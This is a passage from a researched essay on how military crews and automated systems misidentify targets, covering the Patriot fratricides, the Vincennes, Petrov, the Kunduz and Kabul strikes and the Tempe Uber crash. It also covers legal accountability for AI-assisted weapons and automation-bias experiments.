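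On 2 April, 11 days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for the same Iraqi missile. Each report of a missile made the operators more confident in the other reports, and the command centre ordered the launch.

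*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account of the final order. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing, but they left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the system fired as soon as a launcher became available. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right about the interference, the reports from separate batteries may have been much weaker confirmation than they seemed.

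The threshold in these cases came partly from a system designed for nuclear war. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, which the United States briefly operated in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. If Safeguard missed, the result could have been a nuclear explosion on American soil. There were no friendly aircraft at that height for it to hit by mistake, whereas Patriot operated among many of them.

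Army leaders also set the threshold when they chose the automatic mode and taught crews to trust it. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. Operational tests had repeatedly exposed misclassified tracks, but the Army did not fully correct the problem or tell operators about it in training. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre, asked researchers how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom".

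The accounts of discipline over the F/A-18 also differ. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He doesn't say whether the director received the reprimand.

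After the second incident, the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This greatly reduced the danger to friendly pilots, but Hawley thought ballistic missiles would often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets the Patriots were defending, so no one learned how many attacks the new rule would have caused crews to miss.

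### USS Vincennes, 1988

In the Patriot incidents the equipment supplied false information, but on the American cruiser USS Vincennes the information was mostly correct and the crew misreported it. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles seven minutes after detecting it, killing all 290 people aboard.

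The main evidence is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. The ship used Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and weapons control. Its data tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily, from about 7,000 feet when it was 29 nautical miles away to nearly 13,000 feet when the crew fired at 10 miles. But several crew members remembered an aircraft descending through about 7,800 feet.

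An operator had also announced that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. He had seen an IFF code that the Navy associated with F-14s, but he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield and picked up a different aircraft. Aegis recorded only the airliner's civilian code. Another officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship.

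Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats, and General George Crist, who headed Central Command, estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had already refused a request to fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer began shouting that it was descending and speeding up. The anti-air warfare officer repeated this to Rogers without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him.

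Fogarty found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. But Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and its designers had never claimed it could, so Fogarty's conclusion doesn't mean the Navy should have left the decision to the system. The design also made the crew's mistake easier to make, because the large screens in front of the captain couldn't show altitude in real time. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to watch the figures on a small readout. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended displaying "ascending" or "descending" beside the track.

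Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and sent the anti-air warfare officer a letter of censure for not checking it. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked at that range. He also pointed out that the ship had labelled the track "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14. He wrote that Rogers had to treat the aircraft as he would an F-14 as long as it was possibly hostile.

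If Crist was right, the officer who didn't look at the readout bears some responsibility, because one glance might have saved 290 people. If Crowe was right, hardly any evidence available in those minutes would have stopped the shot, and responsibility lies mostly with the people who made the rules. Commanders in the Gulf had received revised rules of engagement after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors. The new rules made clear that commanders didn't have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. In the terms of the threshold rule, the attack on the Stark had drawn attention to M.

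Crowe recommended cancelling the censure, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn. They announced that nobody on the ship would face discipline and that Iran bore heavy responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe was an awkward choice to review the case because he had given the public the first American account, in which the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty contradicted him on both points, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Victims' families later sued the companies that supplied the ship's systems, without success.

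Changes to equipment since then have not removed the problem. On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody died. The Houthis had just attacked the strike group with drones and cruise missiles, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the added stress on the crew. A recent attack is a good reason to raise the estimate of p, but a cruiser escorting an aircraft carrier should also expect many approaching aircraft to be friendly jets returning to the carrier.

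### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

A nuclear warning officer faces an extreme version of the same decision. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko when the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of an American missile and then four more. Petrov judged the warning false. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds, according to press reports quoted by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The story depends mainly on Petrov's own later interviews rather than on a published Soviet inquiry.

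Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected a real American attack to involve a barrage rather than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. The radar was the most useful check because it worked differently from the satellites, so sunlight on clouds couldn't cause the same error in both. But it could have detected real missiles only some minutes later, and a missile from the United States would have arrived within about half an hour, so Petrov had to make his judgment before the radar could settle the question.

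The threshold rule explains why Petrov was right to demand very strong evidence. A wrong response could have started a nuclear war. The harm from a miss is harder to define. It consists mainly of what the Soviet Union would have lost by responding later, such as missiles destroyed in their silos or leaders killed before they could give orders. It excludes the many deaths that an American attack would have caused whatever Petrov reported. If W was even 99 times as large as M, he was right not to endorse the warning unless he was at least 99 per cent sure.

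Supporters of a rapid nuclear response can object that this leaves out deterrence. An enemy who knows that the other side will wait until it is nearly certain of an attack might be more tempted to strike first, which would increase M. The objection has some force if a country's weapons could not survive a first strike. It is weaker for a country with missile submarines at sea, as the Soviet Union had in 1983, because the submarines could retaliate after an attack had landed.

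Engineers decided which satellite signals would produce a warning, and Soviet leaders decided how to respond to one, so Petrov did not set the official threshold for a launch. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* (2020) notes that people credit him with preventing a nuclear attack. That may overstate his role, because his superiors could also have doubted a report of five missiles or waited for the radar. He still gave them a better estimate of p than the computer did.

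Petrov's superiors first praised him and then repeatedly interrogated him. He said he received an official reprimand for mistakes in his logbook that night, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). Petrov, the one who made the right decision, is thus the only person in these incidents known to have received a formal penalty that stood.

### Promises of human control

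Governments have since promised to keep people in charge of nuclear use. In Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to state a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

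A court could not readily enforce either commitment. The Lima statement is not a treaty and has no inspection system. Biden left office two months after making it, so its force in 2026 depends on whether his successor and Xi stand by it. The American statute has a firmer basis because a new president can't repeal it alone, but it declares a policy and sets no penalty for breaking it.

Both promises also concern the decision to use the weapons more than the warning that might prompt it. A president could have full control of the launch order and still rely on software that had mistaken sunlight for missiles. Human control would then protect against the error only if someone like Petrov had the means to question the warning and the standing to be heard. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear posture review went further by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the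 president's decision as well as executing it, though a later administration can replace it.

### Who puts a value on the costs

The mission affects how much error is tolerable, but it doesn't provide values for W and M. Slides from an engineering course, published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), give rough estimates for Patriot: failing to launch could kill thousands of people, and shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. With W at 10 and M at 1,000, the threshold for firing is about 1 per cent. A crew following that rule would fire on an alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being right, and at that rate would hit about ten friendly aircraft for every enemy missile.

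Those are classroom figures, not Army policy, and they depend on the warhead. A missile carrying a chemical weapon might kill thousands in a crowded area, but one with ordinary explosives might kill 20, which would raise the threshold for firing from 1 per cent to 33 per cent. According to the Defense Science Board, fear of chemical warheads influenced the altitude at which the Patriots tried to intercept Iraqi missiles. The mistaken intelligence estimate of October 2002 could therefore have made a much weaker radar alarm seem sufficient reason to fire.

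Even with perfect intelligence, the people who choose the ratio may have more to lose from one mistake than from the other. On the Vincennes, M included the lives of the captain and his crew, while W included the lives of the 290 people aboard the airliner, who had no say in the rules and probably didn't know there was a battle below them. The US Navy had published a warning to pilots in 1987 and challenged the aircraft repeatedly by radio, and Crowe blamed the airliner's crew for not responding. But publishing a warning does not mean that the people on board consented to the risk. The laws of war forbid commanders to ignore civilian lives when setting the threshold, though they don't specify a value for W. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly accepted a known error rate in identifying targets, and the people at risk from those errors had no say either.

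There is still a good case for letting commanders set the ratio. They can't consult passengers before each engagement, and a captain who gave his own sailors no priority could hardly lead them. Governments could at least require commanders to record, before an operation, which losses they compared and how sure a crew must be before it fires. The record would not ensure that the numbers were right, but investigators would know whom to ask about them.

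If no one explicitly sets the threshold for treating an aircraft as hostile, a default setting can fix it in practice. Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were so broad that an ordinary descent could easily look like an attack, and in automatic mode the system would fire unless someone intervened in time. On the Vincennes, an operator labelled the airliner "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, which left the crew looking for proof that it was harmless. He was following an instruction, but censors removed the instruction's name from the public version of the inquiry.

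## What happened to the people involved after earlier errors

Promises to hold people accountable for AI's mistakes mean little if armed forces rarely hold people accountable for human mistakes. People, not AI, misidentified the targets of two American air strikes in Afghanistan, and official investigators examined both strikes. The military disciplined 16 people over the first strike and nobody over the second.

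### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for 30 minutes on a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 people. The Taliban had seized Kunduz five days earlier, and American special forces were defending a police compound there alongside Afghan troops. Other Afghan troops were about to raid a building in the city, and the American ground commander wanted the gunship to support them.

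U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) explains how the gunship crew came to attack the wrong building. The gunship took off 69 minutes early, before the crew had received its usual information. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016), an article for the Pentagon's news service, reports that the aircraft's satellite radio then failed, so the crew could not receive the list of protected sites in flight. After a surface-to-air missile attack, the crew moved away from the city, which made the aircraft's sensors less accurate. When the crew entered the coordinates of the Afghans' target, the sensors pointed at an empty field, so the crew looked for a likely building and found the hospital about 300 metres away.

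The navigator asked the ground force to confirm the target, but nobody there could see it. The controller who relayed the ground commander's requests to the aircraft confirmed it 15 seconds later. When the navigator reported nine men in the compound, the controller replied that the Taliban held the compound, so the men were hostile.

The crew then had a good chance to discover the mistake. The gunship moved back over the city, where its sensors were more accurate, and a crew member entered the coordinates again. This time they led to a different compound, about 400 metres from the hospital. When the navigator asked for more detail, the controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital roughly matched, so the crew kept it as the target.

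The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing, so time pressure doesn't explain this error as well as it explains the one on the Vincennes. MSF had given the hospital's location to several commands, and military databases had listed the building as a hospital for a year. But the crew didn't tell any higher headquarters which building it was aiming at until seconds before it fired.

Officers at headquarters could still have shortened the attack. Cox (2020) reconstructs their response from the investigation's exhibits in *Answers to MSF's Questions in Response to the U.S. Military Investigation*. MSF's country director phoned 11 minutes after the first shot. Fourteen minutes later, a staff member told the operations room that the gunship was hitting the trauma centre. An officer whom Cox takes to be the chief of operations said afterwards that his first reaction was to do nothing,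 because he always gave ground commanders the benefit of the doubt on self-defence. He called for a ceasefire one minute after the last shot.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, appointed Major General William Hickman to investigate, assisted by two other generals from outside the country. According to CENTCOM (2016), the US military command for the region, the three interviewed more than 65 witnesses. Campbell dealt with 12 of the 16 people whose conduct the investigators had questioned, and referred five who had returned to the United States to General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command. One officer was in both groups. The penalties included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that nobody faced a court martial. The military also made condolence payments to more than 170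 people and families, and the Pentagon approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

Campbell was reviewing an operation he had helped launch. Cox quotes a witness statement in which an officer says Campbell had told the ground commander to seize a foothold in the city. Campbell also rejected most of the investigators' general findings as unrelated to the direct cause of the strike. The Pentagon refused calls for an independent inquiry. Campbell's role makes those calls easy to understand, though it doesn't show that he reached the wrong conclusion.

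### When a mistaken attack is a crime

Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But CENTCOM said the strike was not a war crime, a label "typically reserved for intentional acts". Doctors Without Borders replied that a grave breach of the law does not have to be intentional.

Both positions have some legal support, because courts and treaties differ over the state of mind that a war crime requires. For a strike on a protected hospital, the main possibilities are:

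| Attacker's state of mind | Example | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Knows it is a hospital and attacks it | Yes |
| Recklessness | Realises it may well be a hospital and fires anyway | Disputed |
| Negligence | Doesn't realise, but a careful attacker would have | Generally not |
| Reasonable mistake | A careful attacker would have made the same mistake | No |

The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Someone who honestly believes that a hospital is a Taliban base doesn't intend to attack a hospital, even if the belief is careless. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions uses the word "wilfully", which judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read in 2003 as including recklessness. The United States is not a party to either treaty.

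Just Security criticised the Kunduz investigation for not explaining why the errors fell short of recklessness. Evidence of possible recklessness included a second reading of the coordinates that had pointed elsewhere and one crew member's worry that the ground force's description and intentions were vague. Cox, however, cites a statement that the crew "knew with 100% certainty" that it had the right target. If that is true, the crew may have been negligent but was not reckless, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

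A strike can break the law of war without being a crime. The American Society of International Law quotes the investigators' finding that US forces had not identified the hospital as a lawful target and should therefore have presumed it was civilian. The investigators also wrote that those involved had made no attempt to distinguish combatants from others. Cox, a former US Army lawyer, points out that making no such attempt would be a war crime, but he believes that finding is false and the decision not to prosecute was right. The military accepted the finding but denied that a war crime had occurred, which is harder to defend than Cox's position.

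Even without a war crime, military prosecutors could have brought lesser charges, as they did after the McCain collision. Cox thinks the navigator and the fire control officer failed to take feasible precautions. But he reports that every military lawyer he knew who had advised on the case considered criminal charges inappropriate.

Cox mainly blames the word "hostile". The ground commander wanted the gunship to protect the Afghans against hostile acts. The controller called the nine men hostile only because he thought they were on the Taliban's side. The crew took this to mean that someone had declared the men a hostile force, which US troops may attack without waiting for a threat. Nobody in the operation had the authority to do so. Cox's account doesn't explain the choice of the wrong building, but it helps explain why the crew fired on people who showed no weapons. A label on a targeting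 screen could cause the same confusion if its designers and users understand it differently.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike on a white Toyota in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children and Zemerai Ahmadi, a man who worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members. The team that ordered the strike worked from Qatar and made a series of wrong assumptions over eight hours, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. It believed the car carried Islamic State fighters and explosives.

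Central Command first announced that its Kabul drone strike had stopped an imminent threat to the airport. Its commander, General Frank McKenzie, called the strike a "tragic mistake" nineteen days after it happened, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). He also said publicly that he was fully responsible.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the case and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The team had also failed to notice a child shortly before the strike. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports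 that Said called the strike "an honest mistake".

Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. His findings explain why nobody faced trial, but they did not rule out reprimands. After Kunduz, the military had disciplined 16 people without accusing any of them of a war crime. Said left discipline to the commanders. McKenzie and the head of Special Operations Command recommended none, and in December Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice. McKenzie had taken full responsibility for the strike, but nobody penalized him for it.

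Most of the evidence behind these decisions remains secret. Said's full report is classified, and The Intercept (2021) described a one-page public summary. After a lawsuit, The New York Times obtained 66 redacted pages from an earlier inquiry that Central Command never completed (JURIST, *New York Times releases redacted US military report*, 2023). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the people involved made an honest mistake or ignored a warning.

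Said's recommendations for better communication and checks on confirmation bias applied only to strikes in self-defence against imminent threats. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticised this scope as too narrow. It contrasts a soldier who fires at a speeding car at a checkpoint with a drone team that has hours to analyse what it sees. The Pentagon later created a staff to reduce civilian harm, but has since cut that staff.

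### Are machines held to a higher standard?

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argued in a 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal* that if people often escape punishment for mistaken attacks, it may be unfair to reject autonomous weapons because nobody could be punished for theirs. A soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller therefore thinks an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the existing gap for human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because machines don't feel fear or anger and should misidentify fewer targets.

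Whether the accountability gap would shrink depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human crews make 20 mistakes in 1,000 attacks and someone is punished for two of them. If an autonomous weapon made ten mistakes in 1,000 attacks and nobody was punished for any, the number of unpunished mistakes would fall from 18 to ten, although the unpunished share would rise from 90 to 100 per cent. Civilians would be better off with the autonomous weapon. But if its convenience led the army to attack 3,000 targets, there would be 30 unpunished mistakes at the same error rate.

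In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS are autonomous weapon systems), a 2025 reply in the same journal, Bo accepts that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. Present law mostly punishes intended harm, and governments have shown little will to pursue the rest. She quotes the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. For example, the analyst feels that the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes that he acted on good information.

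Bo also doubts that anyone can make the comparison Heller needs. Armed forces mostly combine people with software, so investigators often can't separate a human error from a machine error. Good statistics on human targeting errors are also lacking, and states have not agreed on how many errors a machine may make.

Heller is right about the starting point, as Kunduz and Kabul show. A critic who demands prison for every machine error is asking for more than armies do now. But his prediction that machines will make fewer mistakes is unproven, and weak accountability for soldiers is a poor reason to accept equally weak accountability for software. Bo would rather change the law. She expects prosecutors to rely more on a person's failure to supervise a system and on whether they could foresee the risk.

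### Software as a subordinate

Under the existing doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if he or she knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" under this doctrine.

A commander has a duty to train subordinates, to intervene when they are about to break the law and to discipline them if they do. For software, training would mean designing it to comply with the law and testing whether it does, and intervention would mean monitoring it and stopping it when necessary. Since nobody can discipline a program, any punishment would fall on the people responsible for it. Scharf and Bazzy include developers, procurement officers, commanders and operators among those people.

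Under this proposal, a prosecutor in the warehouse example from the first section wouldn't have to prove that the commander knew the building stored food. It might be enough to prove that test reports showed the software often confused warehouses with depots and that the commander never asked for them. Commanders would then have one less reason to avoid asking for such reports.

Scharf and Bazzy concede that there is a serious objection, which is that a commander can't know a model the way he or she knows a soldier. A commander can watch a lieutenant for months, ask why she made a decision and guess fairly well how she would act in a new town. A model may classify thousands of buildings correctly and then fail on one with an unfamiliar roof, and even its designers may be unable to explain why. It is hard to prove that a commander should have known of an error nobody could predict.

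Yet a commander could know more about a model's error rate than about a lieutenant's, because engineers can test the model on 10,000 images and count its mistakes, which no army could do with a person. The commander can't foresee a particular mistake but can know roughly how often the model errs and ask whether the test conditions resembled those where the army is fighting. "Should have known" would then refer to the risk of error rather than to the particular error. Even this knowledge could become outdated whenever the supplier updated the model.

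A more basic problem is that command responsibility requires a subordinate to commit a crime. Software has no intentions, as Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge, so it can't commit a crime that depends on intent. If everyone honestly believes a false label, there may be no crime for the commander to have failed to prevent. Courts would have to change the doctrine substantially, although the proposal presents the change as an adaptation. Developers also rarely have the effective control over military operations that the doctrine requires of a commander.

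Scharf and Bazzy propose a second route, which would treat people who knowingly contribute to a dangerous system as accessories to a "digital co-perpetrator". They draw on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 of being an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had knowingly supplied weapons for the attack. The comparison is weak because Katanga helped people who meant to commit crimes, while an army that uses unreliable software may have no such purpose. It fits better if officers know that a system regularly marks civilians for attack and keep using it unchanged.

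### Tempe, 2018, and the moral crumple zone

A criminal case over a test car in Arizona shows who may take the blame when a person supervises a machine. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the system failed. She was a human on the loop, as defined in the first section.

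The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, a delay that Uber had added to prevent false alarms. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, but Uber had disabled it in self-driving mode. Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

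The board concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

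Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. An operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Bo quotes Elish's finding from aviation that control shifted increasingly to automated systems while responsibility "remained focused on the figure of the pilot".

The Tempe case fits this pattern only in part. Vasquez could have prevented the death by braking or steering if she had been watching. Bellotti applies the term to a supervisor who can't tell what the right output would have been, but anyone watching the road would have known that the car should stop. Her guilty plea was not obviously unjust. But Uber had given her a dull task that makes people's attention wander, and had removed two safeguards against this. Vasquez had a few seconds to correct the result of decisions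 that Uber's managers had made with plenty of time to think.

The Kunduz penalties were less concentrated on the people nearest the weapon, and included a general as well as members of the aircrew. In the Kabul case, the military found that the whole process had failed and disciplined nobody for that reason. An operator may therefore take too much of the blame, but spreading it widely can also mean that nobody is held responsible.

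### What deters the next error

Punishment can deter only choices that people know they are making. The gunship's crew didn't think it was attacking a hospital, so a longer prison sentence for attacking hospitals would not have prevented the attack. A known penalty for failing to check a target against the list of protected sites might have prevented it, if the crew had been able to consult the list.

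By this standard, the Kunduz outcome is probably the strongest deterrent of the three, because an officer who expects to lose a command over a skipped check has a reason to perform it. The Tempe outcome gives safety operators a strong reason to put away their phones but gives companies little reason to fear prosecution over a bad design. The Kabul outcome adds no personal penalty, though officers may still fear public disgrace or knowing that they killed children. These are judgments about incentives, since three cases can't show how many later errors each outcome prevented.

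Cox expects the Kunduz penalties to do little good and possibly some harm. He thinks the military punished people it had trained badly, and that soldiers who see colleagues punished for honest mistakes may come to resent the rules. His argument has some merit, but he does not measure this effect, and his own account describes checks that two crew members should have made.

Changes in equipment and organisation may prevent more errors than punishment or leniency. After Kunduz, the military began loading the list of protected sites into aircraft before take-off, so a failed radio would no longer leave a crew without it. Uber put two operators back in its cars and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It made these changes even though it faced no criminal charge, probably because another death could have ended its testing programme.

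Punishment could also discourage people from reporting mistakes, but fear among junior staff doesn't seem to have kept the truth about the Kabul strike from the public. According to pages obtained by The New York Times, analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and concluded within three hours that at least three children had died. Senior officials continued to defend the strike for more than two weeks.

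The concern is more serious for mistakes that kill nobody, because no grieving family or reporter will draw attention to them. Civil aviation partly addresses this. American pilots who report an accidental violation to a confidential programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An armed force could offer the same protection to an analyst who approves a false label, catches it before anyone fires and reports it. Its engineers would then learn of a fault that the analyst might otherwise have hidden.

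## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

An analyst can report a false label only after noticing that it is false. Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how often people notice such errors, usually by giving volunteers a computer that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, and c the share of those errors that a reviewer catches. After the review, the share of outputs with an uncaught error is

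e(1 − c).

If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches 30 per cent of its errors, 7 per cent of the outputs are still wrong. To get that down to 1 per cent, the reviewer would have to catch 90 per cent of the errors.

Reviewers also overturn correct outputs. If they do this to a share f of the correct ones, the total share of wrong results becomes

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

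If f is 5 per cent, the total error rate in this example is 11.5 per cent, which is higher than with no review. The reviewer reduces errors only if f is below about 3.3 per cent.

A review that adds more errors than it catches can still be worth having if the ones it catches, such as false depot labels, would do more harm. But a commander who relies on review for protection needs some idea of both c and f.

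### West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

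The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They had done the same task in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey of nine countries. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's wrong advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

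The 92 per cent figure probably includes some cadets who misidentified the aircraft, received the same wrong answer from the AI and stayed with it, so it doesn't show that cadets caught 92 per cent of the AI's errors. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but its numbers suggest otherwise. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, about 519 rounds should have included AI advice. The paper reports 516, so its analysis seems to include nearly all of them.

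The same problem affects the figures for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a computer. The paper reports 44 per cent for cadets and 45 per cent for civilians. Many of these participants had probably just kept a correct answer that the AI confirmed, so neither figure is a usable estimate of f.

Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of aversion, saying that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. But Aegis couldn't identify aircraft types, and the crew misreported its data, which is different from considering a computer's advice and rejecting it.

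The gap between cadets and civilians is probably real. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and civilians gave fewer right first answers, so correcting for this would probably widen the gap. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in warfighting and AI may explain the gap, but they say they can't prove this. They had no group of untrained cadets, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

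Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The paper treats this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But these descriptions did not predict accuracy, because both kinds of adviser gave right and wrong advice at random. A unit that receives new software may have only the supplier's account of its testing, and reviewers who base their trust on that account are well calibrated only if it is true.

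### A little knowledge of AI

The full survey by Horowitz and Kahn covered 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each country. Respondents changed their answers after 23 per cent of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate of changing answers was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

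Changing an answer isn't the same as making an error, since some of the advice was right. The 16 per cent figure is also uncertain because few respondents knew much about AI. Only 25 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

The paper's appendix reports results for people who had done badly in practice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the answers they changed on an AI's advice ended up right. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent did. Knowing about AI may therefore help people decide which advice to take, although the survey didn't assign anyone to learn about it.

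Skill at the task also affected how much people relied on the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. If this holds for intelligence work, an analyst who can recognise a depot without the software is less likely to abandon a correct judgment because of its output.

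### When the computer is usually right

In both aircraft surveys the advice was wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly field such a system. An older experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), used a much more reliable computer. It compared people who had an automated aid in a simulated flight with people who had none. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed figures.

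Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

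The aid missed six events. Students using it overlooked an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. This is an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

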